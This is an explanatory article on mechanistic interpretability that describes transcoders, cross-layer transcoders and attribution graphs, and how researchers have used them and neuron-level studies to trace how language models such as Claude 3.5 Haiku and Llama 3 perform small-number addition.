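# How sparse replacement models represent arithmetic in language models

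## What a sparse replacement model is, and how it is applied to arithmetic

Given the text "calc: 36+59=", a language model such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs 95. The model learned whatever procedure it uses from training on text, and that procedure is encoded in its numerical weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe such internal computations in terms people can follow, and the sparse replacement model is one of their methods. They replace the parts of the network that are hardest to interpret with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at any moment, and draw the computation for one prompt as a graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to small-number addition in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model. Other researchers have studied the same task through the geometry of number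 representations, without sparse units, and describe the computation quite differently.

### From the prompt to the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are the words, parts of words, punctuation marks and numbers that a tokenizer splits text into. Ameisen and colleagues chart the effect of some units on the tokens 0 to 999, so 36, 59 and 95 are each a single token. The model therefore has to produce the whole answer to 36 + 59 in one step and cannot write the last digit first and carry the one.

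For every token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each layer adds to it twice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two additions at layer $l$ and position $t$ as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

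$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The sum in the first line runs over the layer's attention heads, and the second line adds the output of a feed-forward network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both steps only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

Only attention moves information between positions. A head carries $\alpha_{s \to t}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$ from position $s$ to position $t$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is fixed and determines what the head copies. The attention weight $\alpha_{s \to t}$ determines how much position $t$ draws from position $s$, and the model computes it for each prompt with a nonlinear function of the residual streams. Together, the attention weights form the attention pattern. A position can receive information only from itself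 and earlier positions, so the position of "36" never holds information about 59. The model predicts the answer from the residual stream at "=", a token that carries no information about either number, so attention has to bring that information there.

The MLP works on one position at a time. A plain MLP computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

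where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})$ is one neuron. It measures how far the residual stream points in a certain direction, and then writes a direction of its own in proportion. Many newer models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two linear readings:

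$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}x, \quad u_i = W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}x, \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,a$$

A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative. For large positive $g_i$, the usual choices of $\sigma$ give $\sigma(g_i) \approx g_i$, so $a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac14\left[(u_i+g_i)^2 - (u_i-g_i)^2\right]$. A strongly positive activation then corresponds to an input along the sum of the two weight vectors, and a strongly negative one to an input along their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two units, one per sign.

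The model normalizes the residual stream before passing it to an attention block or an MLP, dividing the vector by a number that depends on its size. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with each token's "unembedding" vector. The results are the logits, the scores that become the probabilities of the next token.

### Why researchers replaced the neurons

Researchers have long thought it unpromising to look for the addition procedure by checking which neurons are active at "=" and what each one responds to, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron therefore takes part in many concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer*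 the more practical problem that neuron activations are seldom exactly zero, which makes it hard to say when a neuron is firing.

This view, which motivated the replacement method, has weakened. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were polysemantic across a broad range of activations. But when they looked only at each neuron's strongest activations, the neurons were about as easy to interpret as the replacement units.

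An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few interpretable directions. Sparse autoencoders can describe what the model represents before and after an MLP, but they don't give a readable account of how the MLP turns the first representation into the second, because the MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. One can measure how much a direction before the MLP affects a direction after it on a given input, but the result holds only for that input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a direction for Polish surnames that matters for some later direction on one sentence. This measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether there are sentences where the Polish direction is active and the later one is inactive.

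### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and tries to reproduce the MLP's output $y$:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $a$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is its encoder, the direction it reads, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder, the direction it writes. Training leaves the language model untouched and adjusts the transcoder to minimize

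$$\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a\|_1$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate imitation. The second penalizes activation, which pushes most features to zero on most inputs, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. There are far more features than dimensions in the residual stream, which reduces the need for one feature to represent several concepts. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used for the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features in each layer.

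A transcoder has the same form as a plain MLP, two linear maps with a nonlinearity between them, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) asks why the nonlinearity is an obstacle in the MLP but acceptable in the transcoder. The difference is where the nonlinearity sits relative to the units being analyzed. With sparse autoencoders on either side of an MLP, it lies between the units one wants to connect. A transcoder's hidden units are themselves the units of analysis, so the nonlinearity only determines whether a unit is on, and everything between one unit and the next is linear. Raw neurons would have this advantage too, and Ameisen and colleagues say that the rest of their method could be run on neurons. Transcoders add sparsity and, their makers hope, meaningful units.

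The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) changes one thing. A feature still reads the residual stream at a single layer, but it may write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for the output of the MLP there, Ameisen and colleagues define

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

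JumpReLU gives zero below a learned threshold and leaves the value unchanged above it. Every feature has a separate decoder for each layer it writes to, and the reconstruction at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all features at that layer and before. The two loss terms are

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

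where $N$ is the number of features per layer and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoders of feature $i$ end to end. The tanh levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one and the sum comes close to counting the active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoders closes a loophole: otherwise training could shrink the activations, enlarge the decoders to match, and escape the penalty without making anything sparser.

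Letting features write to multiple layers reduces repetition. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early makes up a smaller share of the stream unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders represent this amplification as a chain of near-identical features, each activating the next, where a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one feature. In the 18-layer model, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. However, the CLT's causal structure differs from the original model's, and for a model with L layers, it has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 on average were active at a token, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active on average.

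### The local replacement model

Once the CLT is trained, the researchers can run the language model with every MLP output replaced by its reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$. This is the replacement model. Its errors accumulate because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the one before, and its most likely next token matches the original model's only about half the time on a test set of varied text. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is closer to the original.

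Researchers first run the original model on the prompt, here "calc: 36+59=", and record its internal values. At each layer and position, they compute the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction, $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, and add it back as a constant, so every layer receives exactly the same input as in the original model. Then they freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values from the recorded run.

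Once the attention weights and normalization denominators are frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold. Attention becomes a weighted sum of linear maps, and normalization becomes division by a constant. A feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold applies, is therefore a linear function of earlier features' activations.

On this one prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. The error term guarantees this match for any set of features, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for whether the two models compute in the same way, and testing it requires perturbing both models and comparing the results.

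Freezing attention also means that the graph can show that "=" received information from "59", but not why the heads attended there. In some tasks, that reason is the explanation for the model's output. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally" because certain heads attend to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the later one.

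### Reading the graph, and testing it

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the logits of the likeliest outputs. An edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source times a linear weight. In the simplest case, two per-layer transcoder features at the same position with no attention involved, Dunefsky and colleagues show that $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the source's decoder and the target's encoder. That number is the same on every prompt, and only the activation varies. For a CLT one first adds up all the decoders that write between the two layers. Where attention carries the signal, the decoder passes through $W_{OV}$ and is scaled by the attention weight.

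In an example with invented numbers, a feature at the position of "36" has activation 4, and a head at "=" gives that position an attention weight of 0.6. The feature's decoder vector, after multiplication by the head's matrix, has a dot product of 0.5 with the encoder vector of a feature at "=". Ignoring normalization, the edge from the first feature to the second is 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2. The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, apart from constant bias terms, so the graph fully accounts for each feature's activity, given the frozen quantities.

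Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph does not explain the influence that comes from them. A graph dominated by error nodes explains little.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, which gives a matrix $A$. The sum

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

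then measures the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. They call these thresholds arbitrary. The number of nodes falls roughly tenfold and the number of edges five-hundredfold, which can still leave hundreds of nodes.

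Researchers do the last simplification by hand. They label each feature based on its strongest examples in ordinary text and the tokens it promotes, then merge features with similar roles into a supernode. In a prompt where the model had to form an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered there, so the researchers merged all three. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic method meant to reduce the labour. For now, the diagrams in published work depend a good deal on human judgement about which features belong together.

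A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by intervening on that model. For a per-layer transcoder, Hanna and Ameisen change the activations from $a$ to $a'$, compute $\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(a' - a)$, and add $\Delta$ to the MLP's output while the model runs. In an example from outside arithmetic, Hanna and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-2 2B a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the activations of its "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features, found on a matching prompt about Oakland, to ten times their usual value. The model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

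Changing a cross-layer feature requires more care because, in the original model, its output at layer 3 may result from its output at layer 2. Changing both would then count the effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers beforehand, holding them at those values, and letting the model run normally in later layers.

A successful intervention is limited evidence that a graph is correct. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the score of a token. Suppressing A will suppress B almost automatically because, with attention frozen, the edge from A to B is little more than the dot product used to calculate it. The effects on C and the output are more informative. The choice of settings also favours a positive result. Ameisen and colleagues picked the range of layers with the largest effect for each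 supernode, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their value because setting them to zero changed too little.

### Operand plots

On most prompts, the least reliable part of the method is the feature's label, because a researcher has to guess what a few dozen snippets of text in which the feature is active have in common. Addition removes much of the guesswork, because there are few enough problems to try them all. Ameisen and colleagues ran the prompt "calc: a+b=" for every $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 99, 10,000 prompts in all, and recorded each feature's activation at "=". An operand plot shows a feature's activations as a 100 by 100 grid, with one operand along each axis and each cell coloured by activation. In the patterns described below, $a$ runs along the horizontal axis.

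| Pattern | What it constrains | Example of a condition |
|---|---|---|
| One vertical stripe | The first operand | $a$ is 36, or in the thirties if the stripe is broad |
| One horizontal stripe | The second operand | $b$ is 59 |
| One diagonal stripe | The sum | $a+b$ is 95, or close to 95 if the stripe is broad |
| Diagonal stripes ten cells apart | The remainder of the sum | $a+b$ ends in 9 |
| Grid of points ten cells apart | The remainders of both operands | $a$ ends in 2 and $b$ ends in 7 |

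The last two rows are easy to confuse without the plot. The condition "$a$ ends in 2 and $b$ ends in 7" holds for 100 of the 10,000 problems, and every one of their sums ends in 9. Someone who saw only samples of text would notice the nines and label the feature "sum ends in 9", which holds for 1,000 problems. Ameisen and colleagues report making mistakes of this kind when they labelled features from text alone. The plot shows which condition the feature responds to, but only for this form of prompt and this position. It doesn't show what the same feature does in other text, such as a newspaper article.

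The small domain also makes the connections between features easier to interpret. The fixed weights between features should describe the replacement model on all prompts, but because millions of features share one residual stream, many pairs that never activate together have large weights between them. These weights, called interference, don't affect what the model does. For addition, the researchers could drop every feature that was active on fewer than 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examine the weights among the rest. An operand plot requires only the activation at one position, so researchers can draw one for an MLP neuron as easily as for a transcoder feature and compare the two.

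## The "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic neurons

Operand plots were first drawn for neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) identified the MLP neurons that matter most when a model does arithmetic and drew a plot for each one. Many of the plots showed bands, stripes or grids that a person could name. They concluded that the models combine many simple rules, each of which raises the scores of some answers, rather than following a general procedure for arithmetic or recalling stored answers. They called this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics".

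Ameisen and colleagues took their plots from this work and matched their features to its categories. Features for a single operand correspond to its operand heuristics, and sum features to its result heuristics. They also kept its main conclusion that the model, seen through their transcoder, uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". They then traced the connections from one heuristic to the next, which the neuron study had not done.

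In this account, a heuristic slightly raises the logits of suitable answers when the operands or the result fit a pattern, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180". Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic direct if the neuron itself promotes the results that fit the pattern. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand and mostly passes information to later layers.

A memorized answer covers a single problem, so storing 36 + 59 = 95 doesn't help with 37 + 59. A model that relied on memory alone would need 90,601 entries to cover every addition problem with operands from 0 to 300. Nikankin and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a robust procedure that works for any operands, like the column addition children learn. A heuristic applies to many problems but isn't enough by itself to determine the answer to any of them.

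### Finding the neurons

The study covers Llama 3 8B and 70B, and the older models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of them fine-tuned on arithmetic. Each prompt has four tokens, as in "226-68=", with operands from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations, and an answer that fits in one token. For each operation, the researchers used 100 prompts to find the relevant parts of the model and another 100 to evaluate those parts. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Most of the detailed results come from Llama 3 8B, which correctly answers 97% of addition prompts in this format.

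To find the parts that matter, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with answer $r$, replaced the activation of one component with its value from another prompt with answer $r'$, and measured

$$E = \frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The score is high when the replacement makes the other prompt's answer likelier and the original answer less likely.

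Few attention heads scored highly. In Llama 3 8B, one head in layer 16 copies the first operand to the "=" position, one in layer 15 copies the second operand, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. The MLPs from layer 16 onward then do most of the computation at "=". A linear classifier could read the answer accurately from the residual stream only at that position and only from layer 16 onward.

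The components that the researchers keep form the circuit, $c$. To test it, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed its faithfulness,

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c)-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M)-NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here $NL$ is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, $M$ is the whole model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component's output replaced by its mean. The circuit for addition, which has six attention heads and all the MLPs, scored 0.97. A circuit can score 0.97 and solve fewer than 97% of the problems, because the correct answer's logit can be close to the highest without being the highest.

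Next, the researchers patched single neurons. In each layer from 16 onward, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. The early MLPs stayed intact in this test, so the result covers the part of the model that produces the answer but leaves out much of the processing that prepares the operands.

### Types of heuristic

Nikankin and colleagues defined the types by looking at the plots. To see which answers a neuron promotes, they compared its output direction with the unembedding vector of each number. The table shows one Llama 3 8B neuron of each type and the five numbers it promotes most.

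| Type | Neuron | Condition | Numbers promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand range | Layer 16, no. 10226 (addition) | First operand from 0 to 50 | 922, 169, 322, 258, 873 |
| Result range | Layer 31, no. 9208 (addition) | Sum from 240 to 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250 |
| Remainder | Layer 29, no. 1647 (subtraction) | Result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336 |
| Digit pattern | Layer 31, no. 2919 (addition) | Tens digit of the sum is 6 | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63 |
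| Identical operands | Layer 30, no. 8806 (subtraction) | Both operands equal | 0, 000, 006, 002, 004 |

The numbers in the first row have no visible pattern, as expected of an indirect heuristic. The other four neurons promote answers that fit their conditions. A sixth type occurs only in division and promotes a small set of unrelated results, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8.

A program then assigned the labels. For a given neuron and heuristic, it takes the following steps:

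1. Record the neuron's activation at "=" for every pair of operands.
2. If the heuristic is direct, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output direction gives to the correct answer.
3. Count the prompts that meet the heuristic's condition, and call this number $k$.
4. Take the $k$ prompts with the highest values and compute the share that meet the condition.
5. Assign the label if the share is at least 0.6.

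A neuron can receive several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation received at least one. The labels are often approximate. The result-range neuron in the table has three: a sum from 240 to 270, a sum from 250 to 300, and a tens digit of 5. The ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259, a range that none of the three labels matches exactly. The ten numbers that the "divisible by 8" neuron promotes most are all multiples of 16.

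### How the rules combine on 36 + 59

Many operand conditions hold for 36 + 59. The first operand is below 50, it ends in 6, and it leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. The second ends in 9 and leaves remainder 4. None of these conditions picks out an answer. The result heuristics do more, and four of them are enough for an illustration. Suppose that each adds one point to every number that fits it:

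| Rule | 95 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 105 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum from 80 to 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum from 90 to 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum is odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum divisible by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only 95 gets all four points. Each rule alone fits many numbers. The narrowest, from 90 to 100, fits 11, and the rule for odd sums fits 500 of the numbers from 0 to 999. Removing the rule for odd sums would leave 95 tied with 90 and 100, but 95 would still win without the rule for 80 to 110. In the real model the points are unequal, since each neuron's contribution depends on its activation and on how strongly it promotes the number.

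None of these rules carries the one from 6 + 9 = 15. The range rules apply to the whole sum, which already includes the carry. But they also require the neuron to detect a property of the sum, and the account doesn't explain how a neuron at "=" computes from two separate operands that their sum is odd.

### Removing the heuristics

If the account is right, removing the neurons for one heuristic should mainly affect the problems to which it applies. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set all of its neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that met its condition and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly before. Accuracy on the first group fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and fell less on the second. They say accuracy on the first group didn't fall further because some neurons stay inactive on prompts that meet their condition, and because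 other heuristics support the same answer, as the rule for 80 to 110 does in the example.

In their second experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that applied to each prompt's operands and correct result, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons associated with heuristics that did not apply. Removing the relevant neurons reduced accuracy much more in all four models.

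This is good evidence that the labels help predict which neurons the model needs for a given problem, but weaker evidence about how the model adds. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the neurons, so they often removed neurons that promote that answer. Removing those neurons would lower accuracy regardless of what computation had activated them.

### How the heuristics emerge in training

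Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model first learns arithmetic in some other way and acquires the heuristics later. They examined published training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons already in place rose gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final heuristic accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, far lower than removing random heuristic neurons did.

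The researchers found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced. However, they started at the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, so the experiment can't show how the model reached that point. Even at the end of training, Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and a model that adds reliably may have developed differently.

### Whether the labels fit too easily

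The 91% figure is less impressive because each neuron has many chances to match and needs only one match to count as a heuristic. The program tests divisors from 2 to 9, and 11, 13 and 15, which gives 83 possible remainders for each operand and for the result. It also tests ranges of several widths and many digit patterns.

The 0.6 threshold is also much stricter for some conditions than for others. A random selection of prompts would have about 10% overlap with "the sum ends in 5", but about 50% overlap with "the first operand is even".

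Direct heuristics have a further problem, because step 2 multiplies the activation by a logit that depends only on the answer. A neuron that promotes 250 to 259 and is equally active on every addition would therefore be classified as a detector of sums in the 250s. Patching excludes neurons whose activation never varies between prompts, but a neuron's activation could vary with the first operand alone, and part of its match would still come from the numbers it promotes.

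Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories, and that there is no independent record of which neuron implements which heuristic. They set the threshold after estimating the false matches by hand. They also suggest that the remaining 9% of neurons, whose plots show no clear pattern, may implement heuristics that people don't yet understand. They may be right, but the same explanation could be given for any neuron, so these neurons aren't evidence for the account.

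Results from a later study, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), suggest that the labels are permissive. The study gave Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and applied the same classification to the neurons that mattered in all three formats. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 594 of 784 such neurons received a label. For multiplication, all 733 did, so receiving a label is little evidence of what any one of them does. The reported counts for addition in symbols total 2,304 labels, almost four per labelled neuron.

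The labels still capture something stable about many of these neurons, even if "implements this heuristic" is often too exact a description. For addition, 53.9% of the neurons belonged to exactly the same families of heuristics in all three formats, compared with about 5% when Naganna and colleagues shuffled the labels.

### Whether a complete set of heuristics is an algorithm

Suppose a model had a reliable rule for every block of ten numbers (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on) and for every remainder on division by 2 and by 5. The two remainders together determine the last digit of the sum, and the block determines the other digits, so the model would add correctly for every pair of operands in its range. It would work in parallel, whereas column addition works from right to left, but its method would still be general within that range and should probably count as an algorithm.

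Nikankin and colleagues argue that Llama 3 8B's heuristics fall short of a genuine algorithm, because the model makes mistakes that such an algorithm would not make. They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower. The errors therefore seem to come from heuristics that work unreliably, and there is no sign that heuristics are missing.

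That answer doesn't settle the matter, because a person who makes slips in column addition is still using an algorithm. It would be better to test whether the method works on numbers outside the range in which the model learned its rules, but an experiment limited to operands up to 300 and single-token answers can't do that.

The heuristics also have more order than Nikankin and colleagues' term "unordered" suggests, since their paper describes indirect heuristics as supplying information to later layers. They also found neurons in the first MLP that respond to properties of a single number. One responds to numbers ending in 8, and another to numbers above 100. Later neurons can use these outputs. The evidence that the models don't use column addition is much stronger than the evidence that they use no algorithm at all.

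Later researchers disagree about the original claim. Deng, Li and Xie (2026) support it for multiplication, concluding in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that models learn a hierarchy of symbolic shortcuts and never the algorithm. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that the heuristics may be parts of a more orderly process, in which separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds of the answer.

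To test this, Baeumel and colleagues exchanged activations between prompts. In one example, the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578, and they replace the activations of its units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the answer changes, giving 573. Across 200 pairs of additions in Llama 3 8B, such exchanges produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. They also plotted some of the neurons and found one in the units group that detects even results and one in the hundreds group that detects results from 900 to 999. They describe this analysis of individual neurons as preliminary.

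These exchanges fit either account, since a neuron for "the result ends in 3" would change only the last digit under either one. The problems also contained no carries, so each digit of the answer depended on only one digit of each operand. In a more informative test with carries, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the units group's activations with those from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. In column addition, the carry would move to the tens and turn 578 into 582. The model shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but not the carry.

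Baeumel and colleagues infer that a separate mechanism handles carries. Range heuristics could be that mechanism, because they estimate the size of the whole sum and the exchange left many of them unchanged. Other heuristics don't fit a digit-by-digit scheme. Divisibility by 8, for instance, depends on a number's last three digits together.

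## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, according to its attribution graph

In the attribution graph that Ameisen and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", some features determine the last digit of the sum and others estimate the size of the whole sum. The estimate already includes the carry, so no step in the graph adds one to the tens, as a person working on paper would after writing down the 5 of 6 + 9 = 15. Baeumel and colleagues found signs of a similar division in Llama 3 8B, between the last digit and the carry.

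The published diagram is simplified, and each box is a group of features that the researchers merged by hand. They left out necessary features that they considered uninteresting, such as those marking the prompt as a maths problem, and chose not to measure how much of the answer the remaining groups explain. The transcoder also misses part of the computation, since its reconstruction of Haiku's MLP outputs has a normalized error of 21.7%. The diagram therefore describes one route from the operands to the answer, and the model may use others.

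### From the operands to the "=" token

At the position of "36", the graph has features for the last digit (_6), the number itself (36) and its approximate size (~30). In these labels, an underscore stands for any digits and a tilde means "approximately". At "59", the graph has the same three kinds of feature, labelled _9, 59 and ~59. The size features work at various scales, so a feature labelled ~30 can be active on 36.

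Operand plots record activity at "=", so they don't help with these early features. For these, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the direct effect of the embedding of each number from 0 to 99 on the feature's encoder. They call the result an embedding weight plot. It can show, for example, that a feature responds to operands in the fifties. For the model's output, an output weight plot shows how much a feature directly raises or lowers the score of each number as an answer.

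Attention heads copy information about the operands to "=", where most of the computation takes place. The features there fall into three main types:

| Type | When the feature is active | Operand plot | Groups in the graph for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add feature | One operand meets a condition | Vertical or horizontal stripes | add _9; add ~57 |
| Lookup-table feature | Each operand meets a condition of its own | Points, often repeated in a grid, or a blurred patch | _6 + _9; ~36 + ~60; ~40 + ~50 |
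| Sum feature | The sum meets a condition | Diagonal stripes | sum = _5; sum ~92; sum = _95 |

An add feature such as "add _9" is active regardless of the other operand. Unlike the "_9" feature, which occurs at the position of "59", it occurs at "=", where the model can use the information as an amount to add. Some add features are active when either operand meets their condition, so their plots show both vertical and horizontal stripes.

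A lookup-table feature activates only when two conditions are both met. The feature "_6 + _9" corresponds to the entry for 6 + 9 in an addition table. The feature "~36 + ~60" corresponds to an approximate entry in a table of larger numbers. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the model needs a step like this between copying the operands and detecting a property of their sum, because of how a feature computes its activation.

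Within each type, conditions vary in precision. Some features require an exact last digit or an exact number, others a range with sharp edges, perhaps 2 or 10 wide, and others a fuzzy range between 2 and 50 wide. A condition can apply to a number's actual value or to a remainder. Remainders modulo 10 and 100 are common, and those modulo 2, 5, 25 and 50 are less common. A few features respond to a written pattern, such as numbers starting with 51, but these have little influence on the answer in the addition graphs.

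Not every feature fits the table. Some are active at "=" on most of the 10,000 addition problems, so they can't distinguish one sum from another. Others have irregular plots that look like mixtures of the main types. One promotes "simple" numbers, meaning small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. The researchers found that the irregular features influence the output less, but they assigned all the types by hand.

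### Features that are easy to confuse

Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature because they were looking only at text samples, in which a number ending in 5 usually came next. An output weight plot would not have revealed the mistake, because "_6 + _9" features directly raise the scores of numbers ending in 5, as one would expect a "sum = _5" feature to do.

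The operand plot distinguishes the "sum = _5" feature from the "_6 + _9" lookup-table feature. Both are active on 36 + 59, but only the "sum = _5" feature is active on 37 + 58, which also equals 95. A "sum = _5" feature is active for all ten ordered pairs of last digits whose sum ends in 5. A "_6 + _9" feature is active for one of those pairs if it requires the 6 to come first, or two if it ignores the order.

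The same kind of test works for the rough features. The sum 10 + 82 is 92, so it should activate "sum ~92", but 10 is too far from 36 for the sum to activate "~36 + ~60". In an operand plot, "sum ~92" is a broad diagonal band across the grid, and "~36 + ~60" is a patch in one part of the grid.

The label "sum = _95" means that the sum is 95 modulo 100, not necessarily that the answer is 95, so the feature should also be active on 97 + 98 = 195. The researchers examined output weights for all numbers up to 999 because a plot that stopped at 99 would show the peak at 95 but not those at 195, 295 and so on.

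Ameisen and colleagues report two other difficulties in labelling features from text, even with operand plots to check against. They struggled to distinguish rough features of different scales, and to tell whether a feature responds only to certain inputs or just appears to because those inputs are common in the text they sampled.

### The exact and approximate pathways

The simplest path through the graph computes the last digit. The "_9" feature at "59" activates "add _9" at "=". Together with the "_6" from the first operand, this activates "_6 + _9", which activates "sum = _5". This path doesn't depend on the tens digits, so the same steps would work for 16 + 29 or 86 + 9.

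Two further paths estimate the size of the sum. The moderately precise one runs through "add ~57" and "~36 + ~60", and the less precise one runs through "~40 + ~50". Together they activate "sum ~92". Each label gives the approximate centre of a fuzzy range, so 36 can count as "near 40" and 59 as "near 57" or "near 60", and the numbers in the labels don't have to add up.

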